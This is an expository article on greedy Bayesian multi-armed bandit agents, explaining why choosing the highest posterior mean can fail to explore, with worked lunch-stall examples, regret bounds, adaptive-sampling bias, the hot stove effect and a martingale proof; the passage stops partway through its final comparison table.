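# Bayesian-unbiased bandit agents: why choosing the highest posterior mean fails to explore

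## The bandit problem and the posterior-mean rule

A Bayesian-unbiased agent repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality, always taking the one with the highest expected reward given everything observed so far. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name, but the behaviour was already known as the greedy or myopic Bayesian policy. For a single choice, no rule earns more on average. Over many choices the rule can do badly, because the agent learns about an option only by taking it. The agent doesn't try an option while it seems second-best, so it may never find out that the option is actually the best.

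An office worker buys lunch every day from one of two stalls, A and B. Each lunch is either good or bad, and each stall has a fixed long-run share of good lunches that she does not know. She learns about a stall only by eating there. If she keeps going to the stall that seems better, she may never find out that the other is better, but if she keeps checking the other, she may eat a lot of bad lunches. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the tradeoff between exploration (choosing in order to learn) and exploitation (choosing what looks best now), and their standard model of it is the multi-armed bandit problem. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that the name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the bandit problem, a gambler faces a machine with several arms, each with its own unknown payout rate, and can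 learn the rates only by pulling the arms.

### The model

An agent chooses among K options, called arms, over T rounds. Arm i has a mean reward μᵢ, its long-run average, which is fixed but unknown to the agent. In each round t, the agent picks one arm, iₜ, and receives a reward. In the simplest version, which is enough for most of what follows, arm i's reward is 1 (a success) with probability μᵢ and 0 (a failure) otherwise. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, lists three essential assumptions: rewards lie between 0 and 1, repeated rewards from the same arm are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the agent sees only the chosen arm's reward.

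That last assumption makes the problem hard. An investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning can see that evening how every stock did, so she learns about all of them whichever she buys and has no need to explore. But a doctor who gives a patient one of two drugs never sees how that patient would have done on the other. Medical trials were the original application of bandit models, and choosing headlines and advertisements for websites is a prominent modern one.

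### Beliefs and how they change

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of each μᵢ, and revises it by Bayes' rule as rewards come in. The revised distribution is the posterior. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for rewards of 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to μ^(a−1) · (1−μ)^(b−1) on the interval from 0 to 1, and its mean is a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, under which every value of μ is equally plausible.

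Bayes' rule updates the agent's belief by multiplying its density by the probability of what the agent observed, which is μ for a success and 1−μ for a failure. A success therefore raises the first exponent by one, turning Beta(a, b) into Beta(a+1, b), and a failure raises the second, turning it into Beta(a, b+1). If the agent's beliefs about the arms are independent, only the belief about the chosen arm changes. Banihashem and colleagues point out that a Beta prior with whole-number parameters is the belief of someone who began with the uniform distribution and has since seen a+b−2 results.

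Suppose the worker has eaten one good lunch at A in the past and has never tried B. Her beliefs are Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 1). Each day she goes to the stall with the higher mean, and tosses a coin if the two are level. Five days might go like this:

| Day | Belief about A | Mean | Belief about B | Mean | Choice | Lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | A | good |
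| 2 | Beta(3, 1) | 0.750 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | A | bad |
| 3 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.600 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | A | bad |
| 4 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.500 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | B (coin toss) | bad |
| 5 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.500 | Beta(1, 2) | 0.333 | A | good |

After day 5 her belief about A is Beta(4, 3), with mean 0.571, and her mean for B is 0.333, based on one bad lunch. Her estimate of B cannot change until she eats there again, and she will not do that until A's mean has fallen to 0.333. That would take five bad lunches in a row at A (4/12 = 1/3), and every good lunch there adds two to the number of bad ones needed.

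Suppose A's lunches are actually good half the time. She returns to B only when the number of bad lunches at A from day 6 on, minus twice the number of good ones, reaches five. Let q be the probability that this count ever rises one step above its current value. A bad lunch raises it one step immediately, while a good lunch leaves it three steps to climb, so q = ½ + ½q³. The relevant solution is q ≈ 0.618, and the probability of climbing five steps is q⁵, or about 9%. She therefore has about a 91% chance of never eating at B again. This probability is the same whether B's lunches are good 20% or 90% of the time, because the calculation depends on B only through its one bad lunch.

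### The rule, and two rules that resemble it

An index rule gives each arm a number, its index, and picks the arm with the largest. The worker follows the posterior-mean rule, in which an arm's index is the expected value of μᵢ given the prior and all data so far. The worker recomputes the indices every round and breaks ties uniformly at random. Russo and colleagues, who write the rule as an algorithm for Beta beliefs, allow any way of breaking ties, while Banihashem and colleagues also break them uniformly at random. The tie-breaking method matters most at the beginning, when an agent with the same prior for every arm chooses by the tie-break alone.

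The sample-mean rule uses a simpler index, the average reward observed from the arm so far, with no prior at all. (Confusingly, "the greedy algorithm" can refer to either rule.) It needs at least one observation of every arm before it can start, since an arm without data has no average. The two indices are close relatives. After s successes in n trials, the posterior mean under a Beta(a, b) prior is

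(a + s)/(a + b + n),

which is a weighted average of the prior mean a/(a+b), with weight a+b, and the sample mean s/n, with weight n. So the prior behaves like a+b extra observations. For an arm with thousands of trials the two indices hardly differ, but for an arm with one or two trials they can be far apart.

Choosing the arm most likely to be the best also sounds equivalent, but it isn't, as a small example shows. Both arms have a uniform prior. Arm X has had 14 successes in 20 trials, and arm Y has had one success in its only trial.

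- The posterior-mean rule picks X. Its belief is Beta(15, 7), with mean 15/22 ≈ 0.682, against Beta(2, 1) and 2/3 ≈ 0.667 for Y.
- The sample-mean rule picks Y, whose average is 1.0 against 0.7.
- Choosing the arm most likely to be best also picks Y. The probability that Y's mean reward exceeds X's is 1 − (15·16)/(22·23), or about 0.526.

The third result, that Y is probably better than X but worse in expectation, arises because the belief about Y leans towards high values but has a long tail of low ones. Y is slightly more likely than not to beat X, but its losses tend to be larger than its wins. An agent who wants the most reward from the next round should consider the size of the difference as well as its sign, so the posterior-mean rule is correct to choose X when only one round matters.

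### What the index leaves out

The posterior-mean rule fails to explore because it considers only the next round. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both have mean 0.5, so the rule chooses between them at random, even though they represent very different beliefs. An agent who holds Beta(1, 1) knows nothing about the arm and considers a mean reward of 0.05 as likely as 0.95. An agent who starts there and sees 198 trials, split evenly between successes and failures, ends up with Beta(100, 100), which puts the mean reward within about 0.07 of 0.5 with roughly 95% probability. One more success would raise the mean of Beta(1, 1) from 0.5 to 0.667, but would raise the mean of Beta(100, 100) only to 0.502.

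A trial of the little-known arm may reveal something that improves a thousand later choices, while a trial of the familiar arm will reveal almost nothing. The posterior-mean index ranks the two arms equally because it counts only the expected reward of the trial itself, which is the same for both.

Russo and colleagues give an example in which choosing the highest posterior mean works badly. An agent with uniform priors has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. The posterior means are about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.43. The agent picks the first arm and will probably go on picking it forever, because after a thousand trials its posterior mean will barely change. Neglecting the second arm is sensible, because it has practically no chance of being the best. But the third arm has an 18% chance. If many rounds remain, it would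 be worth using a few dozen to test that arm, but the agent is unlikely ever to do so. Rules such as upper confidence bounds, which add a bonus for uncertainty, and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, would make the agent try the third arm again but not the second.

### Regret

To say how bad this is, one needs a measure. Total reward will not do, since some problems simply offer more of it than others: a worker with two poor stalls eats badly however well she chooses. The usual measure is regret, the expected reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the largest of the mean rewards, then regret after T rounds is

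R(T) = μ*·T − (μ of the arm chosen in round 1 + … + μ of the arm chosen in round T),

averaged over the randomness in the rewards and the choices. The formula contains mean rewards and not the rewards the agent actually got, so a lucky lunch at the worse stall still counts as a mistake. If A's lunches are good 50% of the time and B's 80%, every lunch at A adds 0.3 to regret.

A bad rule can have low regret on a single problem. Slivkins gives the extreme example of an algorithm that always plays arm 1, which has zero regret whenever arm 1 is the best. One remedy is to measure a rule's regret in the worst case over all problems. Another is to use Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior from which the mean rewards μᵢ are drawn. Here the prior is both the agent's belief and the true distribution of the μᵢ, so high Bayesian regret cannot be due to a mistaken prior.

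How regret grows with T matters most. If the average loss per round, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero, the agent in effect learns which arm is best. This doesn't happen when R(T) grows in proportion to T. In the example above, someone who picked a stall by coin toss every day, without learning anything, would have regret of 0.15·T. An agent with linear regret therefore has the same growth rate as one who learns nothing, though the constant may be smaller. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, describe sublinear Bayesian regret as the standard minimum requirement for a useful bandit algorithm.

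A rule that learns a great deal still fails this test if it has a fixed probability of getting stuck. After day 5, the worker has a 91% chance of never leaving A, with a regret of 0.3 per lunch, so her expected regret from then on is at least 0.27 per round, however well she does in the other 9% of cases. Her example involves one unlucky week, but the problem is general. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if one of two arms starts with the higher expected reward, the agent has a positive probability of never trying the other, and that this leads to linear Bayesian regret under mild conditions on the prior. Failure is common in bandit problems but not universal, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies the kinds of problem in which it doesn't occur.

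On a given two-armed problem whose mean rewards differ by Δ, the best attainable regret grows like (log T)/Δ. In the worst case over all problems, it grows like √T, or √(KT) with K arms. Slivkins presents matching lower bounds for both. No algorithm can beat √(KT) by more than a constant factor on every problem, and any algorithm that does reasonably well on all problems has regret of at least a multiple of log T on each problem where some arm is worse than the best.

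Both rates follow from the number of trials needed to tell two arms apart. If their mean rewards differ by Δ, this takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials. Each trial of the worse arm adds Δ to regret, so learning which arm is better adds about 1/Δ, ignoring logarithms. This regret grows as the gap shrinks, until Δ is about 1/√T. At that point, telling the arms apart takes nearly all T trials, and regret is about √T. If the gap is smaller still, the agent may never learn which arm is better, but this hardly matters because regret can't exceed Δ·T.

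Ignoring constants, for Δ = 0.3, (log T)/Δ is about 31 after 10,000 rounds and 46 after a million. The worst-case rate √T gives 100 and 1,000. The worker's 0.27 per round adds up to 2,700 and 270,000.

### One agent or many

The word "unbiased" comes from Banihashem and colleagues' classification of customers in a model of online shopping. Customers arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews, buy one of two products, leave a review and never come back. Each customer uses the reviews to compute an index for each product. Optimists set the index above the product's average rating and pessimists set it below, by an amount that shrinks as reviews accumulate. "Unbiased" customers use the average itself, which is the sample-mean rule. "Bayesian-unbiased" customers start from a prior and use the posterior mean.

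This story, in which each person chooses only once, is mathematically the same as that of the office worker, who makes hundreds of choices. Slivkins proves that the posterior depends only on the prior and the record of choices and rewards, not on the method that produced the record. A newcomer who shares the common prior and reads the full record therefore has the same beliefs as a single long-lived agent would at that point, and makes the same choice under the posterior-mean rule. Every result about regret applies to both cases.

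A customer who buys only once serves her own interests well by taking the product with the highest posterior mean. Any harm falls on later customers, who learn nothing new from her purchase about the product she passed over. The office worker who follows the same rule bears any such harm herself, because she has to make her later choices from the record her earlier ones left.

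## What "unbiased" means here, and why mistakes do not cancel out

"Bayesian-unbiased" describes how an agent turns beliefs into choices, not whether its beliefs are accurate. Statisticians also use "unbiased" in two senses that do concern accuracy, and the posterior mean satisfies only one of them. Even if an agent's estimates are right on average, its mistakes don't cancel out, because it keeps collecting evidence about the arms it overrates and stops collecting evidence about the arms it underrates.

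### Three meanings of the word

"Unbiased" means that the agent's index carries no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Banihashem and colleagues suggest reading an index as a certainty equivalent, the smallest guaranteed reward that the agent would accept instead of trying the arm. On this reading, an optimistic agent behaves as if it likes risk, a pessimistic agent as if it dislikes risk, and a Bayesian-unbiased agent as if it is neutral towards risk. An agent can be Bayesian-unbiased even if its posterior means are inaccurate. Some of Banihashem and colleagues' results cover Bayesian-unbiased agents whose priors have nothing to do with the real mean rewards.

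"Unbiased" can also mean right on average over the prior. Suppose each of many office workers has a different new stall to try, and the stalls' shares of good lunches follow the workers' common prior. Some workers will overestimate their stall and others will underestimate theirs, but their posterior means will average to the prior mean.

This works because posterior means form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. For Beta beliefs the proof takes one line. Suppose the agent's belief about an arm is Beta(a, b), with mean m = a/(a+b). If the agent tries the arm, it expects a success with probability m, which would move the mean to (a+1)/(a+b+1), and a failure with probability 1−m, which would move it to a/(a+b+1). The expected new mean is

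[m(a+1) + (1−m)a]/(a+b+1) = (a+m)/(a+b+1) = m,

where the last step uses a = m(a+b). If the agent tries some other arm instead, and its beliefs about the arms are independent, the mean simply stays at m. Either way the expected change is zero, so no method of choosing arms can make the posterior means drift up or down on average.

Denrell (2024) proves the same thing in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* for any prior and any reward distribution, in a setting where the learner's early belief determines how many more observations to take. Denrell points out that a rational agent who could predict which way new evidence would move a belief would already have moved it. Banihashem and colleagues' proof that the agent may never try an arm also rests on this property.

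The usual textbook definition of "unbiased" is stricter. It requires that, for every fixed true value, an estimator's average over repeated samples equals that value. The sample mean meets this standard when the experimenter fixes the number of trials in advance. The posterior mean doesn't, because the prior pulls it towards the prior mean. In Denrell's example, a learner has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and makes one observation with noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is then half the observation, so on average it is 2.5 when the true value is 5, which is too low, and −2.5 when the true value is −5, which is too high by the same amount. Over the whole prior, such errors balance.

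### Overrated arms get corrected, underrated arms do not

The worker's low estimate of stall B is likely to last because she has stopped eating there. If she had overestimated the stall, she would keep going back, and the bad lunches would lower her estimate. Banihashem and colleagues note that an agent's belief about an arm converges on the true mean reward if the agent chooses the arm infinitely often, and that otherwise the agent eventually stops getting new information about the arm.

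Suppose that a new stall opens. The worker knows from long experience that her usual stall serves good lunches 40% of the time, and she has a uniform prior for the new one. Its prior mean of 0.5 beats 0.4, so she tries it. A good first lunch raises the mean to 2/3 and she goes back the next day. A bad first lunch lowers it to 1/3 and she never returns, since nothing will now change her estimate of either stall. After two days, her record at the new stall is one of these:

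| Lunches at the new stall | Probability if half its lunches are good | Sample mean | Probability under the uniform prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| good, bad | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| good, good | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Suppose first that a stall's lunches are good half the time. A bad first lunch leaves the sample mean in the worker's record at 0 permanently. A good one leads to a second lunch, which is equally likely to keep the mean at 1 or lower it to 1/2. The sample mean is therefore, on average, ¼ · ½ + ¼ · 1 = 3/8, not 1/2.

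Averaging over all the stalls in the uniform prior changes the probabilities of the last two records, because a good first lunch is evidence of a good stall and raises the chance of a second good lunch to 2/3. The posterior means then average ½ · ⅓ + ⅙ · ½ + ⅓ · ¾ = 1/2, which is the prior mean.

So the worker's beliefs are right on average, even among stalls that start with a bad lunch. The average share of good lunches at those stalls really is 1/3, as she believes. If only the next lunch mattered, she would be correct to leave. But that 1/3 is an average over very different stalls. After one bad lunch her belief is Beta(1, 2), which gives a probability of 0.6² = 0.36 that the stall's share exceeds 0.4. So more than a third of the stalls that workers like her abandon are better than the one they go back to, and none of these workers will find out whether the stall she left was better.

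It also matters which stalls the errors fall on. For a stall with a given true share μ, the expected sample mean after two days is μ(1+μ)/2, and the expected posterior mean is 1/3 + μ/6 + μ²/4:

| True share of good lunches | Expected sample mean | Expected posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.627 |
| Average over the uniform prior | 0.417 | 0.500 |

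The sample mean is too low at every quality. The posterior mean is too high for bad stalls and too low for good ones, and these errors cancel in the bottom row, but their effects on her lunches don't. If the new stall's true share is 0.2 and she has left it believing 1/3, her error does no harm, because both numbers are below 0.4 and she is right to stay away. If the true share is 0.8 and she has left with the same estimate, she loses 0.4 good lunches a day from then on. This happens with probability one in five, because that is how often such a stall serves a bad first lunch.

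### Bias in adaptively collected data

Statisticians face the same asymmetry when they analyse data collected for another purpose. For example, a drug company might run a trial that moves patients towards whichever treatment looks promising, and a scientist might later use the data to estimate how well each treatment worked. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two conditions, no arm's sample mean is too high on average, and that it is too low on average whenever the arm's own results affect how often the experimenter chooses it.

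One condition, "Exploit", requires that if a rule picks an arm when its sample mean is low, it also picks that arm when the sample mean is higher, given the same number of trials and the same results elsewhere. The other, "independence of irrelevant options", requires that when a rule passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which of the remaining arms it picks. With only two arms, Exploit is enough. The sample-mean rule satisfies both conditions, but so do upper-confidence-bound rules, which explore deliberately. Exploration can therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

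In Nie and colleagues' simplest example, an experimenter tries two arms once each and gives the third trial to the arm with the better result, or to arm 1 if they tie. The bias of arm 1's sample mean is

−½ · μ₁(1−μ₁) · μ₂.

With μ₁ = 1/2 and μ₂ = 1, arm 2 always succeeds, so arm 1 gets a second trial only after a success. As with the new stall, the bias is −1/8. With μ₂ = 0 there is no bias, because arm 1 gets its second trial whatever happened in the first. The better arm can have the less accurate record. If μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₂ = 0.8, the biases are −0.036 for arm 1 and −0.008 for arm 2.

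The bias in an arm's sample mean can fade, but only if the agent keeps trying that arm. Nie and colleagues simulated three arms with normally distributed rewards and means of 2, 1.5 and 1, running each rule a thousand times for 500 rounds. Under lil' UCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, the bias in the best arm's sample mean soon shrank to zero. Under the sample-mean rule, it levelled off below zero. They explain that the sample-mean rule sometimes gets stuck on a worse arm. This happens only when the best arm's average is too low at the time, and the agent then never tries that arm again to correct it.

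Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula. If N is the number of times the agent has chosen an arm, then

bias of the sample mean = −Cov(sample mean, N)/E[N].

The total reward from the arm is the sample mean times N. Its expected value is μ · E[N], since each trial yields μ on average, whatever led the agent to make it. The covariance between the sample mean and N is therefore μ · E[N] minus E[sample mean] · E[N], and dividing it by −E[N] gives the bias. For the stall with a true share of one half, E[N] is 3/2 and the covariance is 3/16, so the bias is again −1/8.

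The formula also explains why the total reward shows no such bias. If a thousand workers each tried a stall of this kind, over two days they would eat about 1,500 lunches there, of which about 750 would be good. The pooled share is 1/2, the correct value. Giving each worker's average equal weight produces 3/8 because a one-lunch record then counts as much as a two-lunch record, and all the one-lunch records are bad.

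Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because the paper's theorem applies only when the analyst fixes the arm and the stopping time beforehand. Stopping when results look good pushes the sample mean up. For example, if arm 1's true mean μ₁ is 1/2 and an experimenter alternates between two arms until the first success on arm 1, that arm's expected sample mean is about 0.69. Selecting an arm because it looks best also pushes its sample mean up. When the lil' UCB algorithm is used to find the best arm, it chooses which arms to sample, decides when to stop and then reports a winner. Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias in the reported arm's sample mean is always upward.

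A posterior mean based on the correct prior has neither problem when averaged over that prior. It equals the average true mean reward among all cases with the same record, and stopping or picking an arm because of the record doesn't change that average.

### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists and psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, a name from Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). It refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. Observers usually attribute caution and resistance to change to traits of the person or organisation, such as a dislike of uncertainty. Denrell and March propose that learning itself can produce the same behaviour, because learners repeat whatever has worked. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a later survey chapter, also applies the idea to mistrust.

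Denrell's later paper shows that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. A learner observes two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then takes ten more observations if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, because the ten new observations outweigh the first two, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. The expected final average is −0.14. With a standard deviation of 5 it is −0.71, so the bias is larger for more variable options. A learner with no dislike of risk may therefore underrate risky options more than steady ones, and appear risk-averse.

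This learner takes a plain average and ignores how the sample arose, but bias doesn't require such naivety. In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011), Le Mens and Denrell prove that even people who process their information perfectly, and know how they came to have it, can make systematic errors if their search is "interested", meaning they care about the outcomes they meet along the way and not just about learning. Le Mens and Denrell argue that a preference for one's own group, or for popular options, can arise this way without any irrationality.

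That seems to conflict with the martingale property, under which rational beliefs are right on average. Denrell resolves the conflict by counting learners instead of averaging their beliefs. Suppose the learners are Bayesian, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and follow the same plan of taking either ten more observations or one. When the noise has variance 5, 57.7% of them end up believing that their option has a negative mean, although they all know that only half of the options do. If the sample size were fixed in advance, the share would be 50%.

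Their beliefs still average zero. The negative beliefs stay near the prior mean because they come from few observations, while the positive ones come from many and can move further. The workers at the new stalls show the same pattern after two days. Half of them have a posterior mean below 1/2 and only a third have one above, but the means above are further from 1/2.

The effect can also build up across a group. Customers avoid products with poor reviews, so a product with an undeserved bad rating gets few new reviews to correct it, while one with an undeserved good rating gets plenty. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this the collective hot stove effect, and tested their model of it on more than 160 million ratings from sites including Amazon, Yelp and Goodreads.

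## How an arm comes never to be tried, and what that costs

The worker whose usual stall served good lunches 40% of the time tried the new stall because she estimated that its lunches would be good 50% of the time. If the figure for her usual stall had been 51%, she would have gone there instead. Neither estimate would ever have changed, so she would never have tried the new stall.

Under her uniform prior, the new stall is better with probability 0.49. If it is better, its share is between 0.51 and 1, an average advantage of 0.245. She therefore loses 0.49 × 0.245 ≈ 0.12 good lunches a day on average, or about 30 over a year of 250 working days. One visit to the new stall would give her 0.01 fewer good lunches on average.

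If the worker knows that her usual stall's share is k, and k is above 0.5, she loses (1−k)²/2 a day on average, which is 0.08 for k = 0.6 and 0.02 for k = 0.8. She loses most when k is only just above 0.5, which is when the two stalls look almost equally good to her.

Unlike most agents, who are unsure about both arms, she has no doubts about her usual stall. An agent who is unsure about the favourite may see enough bad results from it to try the other arm. But this doesn't always happen, and a short proof gives a minimum probability that the agent never tries the other arm.

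### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the mean rewards of two arms come from some prior, and the agent's beliefs match that prior exactly. Let g be the prior gap, the amount by which arm 1's expected reward exceeds arm 2's before any data, and suppose g is positive. If the agent follows the posterior-mean rule, the probability that it never chooses arm 2 is at least g. This is Theorem 6.1 in the 2023 conference version of *Bandit Social Learning under Myopic Behavior* by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, who credit the proof to the mathematician Mark Sellke.

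Nothing else about the prior matters, and neither does the number of rounds. The beliefs can have any shape, and they can be correlated, so that results from one arm carry information about the other.

The proof follows the agent's current estimate of arm 1's lead. Call this estimate Zₜ:

Zₜ = (posterior mean of arm 1 before round t) − (posterior mean of arm 2 before round t).

At the start, Z₁ = g. The agent chooses arm 1 whenever Zₜ is positive, so it can choose arm 2 only in a round where Zₜ is zero or negative.

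Each posterior mean is a martingale, as the previous section showed for Beta beliefs, and so is the difference between two posterior means. Both results follow from Bayes' rule and don't depend on the Beta distribution, so they also hold for correlated beliefs.

Now let τ be the first round in which the agent chooses arm 2. If that doesn't happen in the T rounds available, set τ = T+1. Someone who watches the agent's record knows at each point whether τ has arrived, without needing to see the future. Probabilists call such a time a stopping time. The optional stopping theorem states that if a martingale stops at a stopping time with a fixed deadline, its expected value at that moment equals its starting value. Therefore

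E[Z_τ] = g.

There are two kinds of case to average over. If the agent does choose arm 2, then Z_τ is at most zero. If the agent never chooses arm 2, then Z_τ is at most 1, because mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the agent never chooses arm 2. The first kind of case adds nothing positive to the average and the second adds at most p × 1, so

g = E[Z_τ] ≤ p.

This holds for every T, so the probability that the agent never chooses arm 2 over an infinite horizon is also at least g.

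The idea behind the algebra is that a rational agent can't expect to change its mind. If the worker were certain to try stall B one day, she would be certain that her estimate of A's lead would fall to zero or below by then. But her estimate today is positive, and it has to equal the average of her possible estimates on the day she switches. So in some possible futures A must stay ahead throughout, and she never tries B.

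### What the proof needs

This argument works only if the agent's beliefs match the distribution that the mean rewards come from, because otherwise Zₜ need not be a martingale. An agent with mistaken beliefs can also fail, but proving it takes a different argument. Even with correct beliefs, g is an average over the prior and not a guarantee for each pair of arms. Suppose stall A has a prior of Beta(2, 1) but is one of the rare stalls that never serve a good lunch. A's posterior mean falls to 0.5 after one bad lunch and to 0.4 after a second, so a worker with a uniform prior for B, whose mean is 0.5, will certainly have left A by then.

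The proof uses the posterior-mean rule only to assume that the agent never chooses arm 2 while arm 1's mean is higher. This holds however the agent breaks ties. An agent who adds a bonus for uncertainty, or sometimes picks an arm at random, may choose arm 2 while Zₜ is positive, so the proof no longer works.

The last inequality holds because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If mean rewards could range from 0 to R, the final lead could be as large as R, and the guaranteed probability would be g/R.

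The deadline rules out a well-known trick. If a gambler has unlimited time and credit, bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin, and quits as soon as he is a dollar ahead, he will eventually quit with probability 1. Each bet is fair, yet his expected winnings are one dollar, not zero. With a deadline, time sometimes runs out while he is in debt, and these losses exactly cancel the wins in expectation. The result carries over to an infinite horizon because Zₜ always lies between −1 and 1, so unlimited debt can't build up.

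If the two prior means are equal, g is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is easy to fix by restarting the argument after the first result.

### Arms that the agent tries and then drops

After any history of choices and rewards, the posterior serves as a new prior, so the theorem applies again. The probability that the agent never again chooses the arm that currently has the lower posterior mean is therefore at least the current difference between the two posterior means.

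After the worker's first five days, her means for A and B were 4/7 and 1/3. The difference is 5/21, so with probability at least 0.238 she will never eat at B again. This is lower than the earlier figure of 91% partly because that figure was calculated assuming A's true share was one half, while 0.238 is a lower bound on the average over every share she still thinks possible for A.

Restarting the argument after the first pull also covers equal priors. Two arms with uniform priors both have mean 0.5, so the agent picks one at random. If the pull succeeds, that arm leads by 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and with probability at least 1/6 the agent never tries the other arm. A failure puts the chosen arm behind by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the agent switches, and with probability at least 1/6 it never returns.

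An agent with continuous beliefs (ones that give no probability to an exact tie between the true mean rewards) is certain to eventually abandon one of two arms for good, and that arm may be the better one. Suppose the agent chose both arms infinitely often. Both posterior means would then converge on the true mean rewards, which differ. From some round onwards, the worse arm's posterior mean would stay below the better arm's, and the agent would stop choosing it, which contradicts the assumption. Algorithms that explore enough to achieve logarithmic regret on every problem never stop choosing either arm, though they choose the worse one less and less often.

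### An exact calculation

The bound g is only a minimum. We can calculate the exact probability that the worker never tries B from her starting beliefs, Beta(2, 1) for A and Beta(1, 1) for B. The prior gap is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Suppose she goes to B when the stalls' posterior means are equal, the assumption most favourable to exploration.

After s good lunches and f bad ones at A, the mean for A is (2+s)/(3+s+f). This falls to 1/2 when f = s+1, so she first tries B when her bad lunches at A outnumber her good ones. Until then, bad lunches minus good ones is a random walk that goes up by one with probability 1−μ and down by one with probability μ, where μ is A's true share of good lunches.

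As in the earlier calculation, let q be the probability that the count ever rises one step. Here a good lunch leaves it two steps to climb, so

q = (1−μ) + μq².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = (1−μ)/μ, and the smaller one is correct. If A's share is one half or less, q = 1 and she is certain to try B eventually. If A's share is above one half, she tries B with probability (1−μ)/μ and otherwise never does.

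It remains to average over her belief about A. The Beta(2, 1) density is 2μ, so the part of it that belongs to workers who never try B is

2μ · [1 − (1−μ)/μ] = 4μ − 2, for μ between 1/2 and 1.

The area under this line is 1/2, so half of all workers with these beliefs never eat at B. That is three times the proportion the theorem guarantees.

Adding up the probabilities by the day a worker first tries B gives the same answer. The probability that this happens after exactly one lunch at A is 1/(1·3) = 1/3. After three lunches it is 1/(3·5) = 1/15, after five it is 1/(5·7) = 1/35, and after seven it is 1/(7·9) = 1/63. The full series adds up to 1/2. The worker in the opening example, who had a good lunch and then two bad ones, was the 1/15 case. By day 10, about 45% of workers have tried B, and fewer than 5% will try it for the first time after that. If workers toss a coin whenever the stalls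 are level, as that worker did, the proportion who never try B rises from 50% to about 55%.

Most of those who never try B are right not to. They stay with A because it keeps serving good lunches, and among them A's average share is 5/6. B was better than A with probability 1/3 at the start, but among the workers who never try B it is better in only one case in six. Going back to workers in general, the probability that a worker never tries B and that B is better is

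∫ (4μ−2)(1−μ) dμ = 1/12,

where the integral runs from 1/2 to 1, and 1−μ is the probability that B's share exceeds μ. To turn this into regret, replace 1−μ by (1−μ)²/2, the average amount by which B's share exceeds μ, with a value of zero if it doesn't. The integral is then 1/96. Over T rounds, Bayesian regret is therefore at least T/96.

That is about 0.0104 good lunches a day, or 2.6 in a working year, far less than the 30 that the worker with the 51% stall loses. Someone who knew both shares from the start would average 3/4 of a good lunch a day, compared with 2/3 for someone who always ate at A. The difference is 1/12 of a good lunch a day, and the workers who never try B account for a loss one eighth that size. T/96 leaves out the losses of workers who try B, have a bad lunch or two, and then wrongly drop it.

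The loss per round is small but never shrinks. It adds up to 104 after 10,000 rounds, about the same as the worst-case benchmark √T, and to more than ten times that benchmark after a million.

### Where the factor of three goes

The proof gives 1/6, but the true value is 1/2. In this example, the estimated lead Z is exactly zero when the worker first tries B, because her count moves one step at a time and can't jump past the tie. The cases in which she tries B therefore contribute nothing to E[Z_τ], so they don't account for any of the gap between 1/6 and 1/2.

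All of the loss comes from the cases in which she never tries B. The proof replaces her final estimate of A's lead by 1, the largest value that any lead could have. But B's mean stays at 1/2, so the lead can't exceed 1/2, and on average it settles at 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3. The exact relation is

prior gap = (probability of never trying B) × (average final lead in those cases),

which here is 1/6 = 1/2 × 1/3. Replacing 1/3 by 1 makes the guaranteed probability three times too small.

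The same relation explains why the bound is so weak in the example with the 51% stall. The theorem guarantees only a 0.01 probability that the worker never tries the new stall, although she is certain never to try it. She learns nothing, so even a lead as narrow as 0.01 lasts forever. The probability of never trying the stall, multiplied by the lead, is then 1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The table compares the bound with the exact probability in five cases, with ties going to the arm that is behind. The third row describes an agent who had uniform priors for both arms and whose first trial was a failure. The fourth describes the worker after day 5.

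| Arm ahead | Arm behind | Difference in means (the bound) | Exact probability that the agent never chooses the arm behind, or never again |
|---|---|---|---|
| known to pay 0.51 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.010 | 1 |
| Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.167 | 0.40 |
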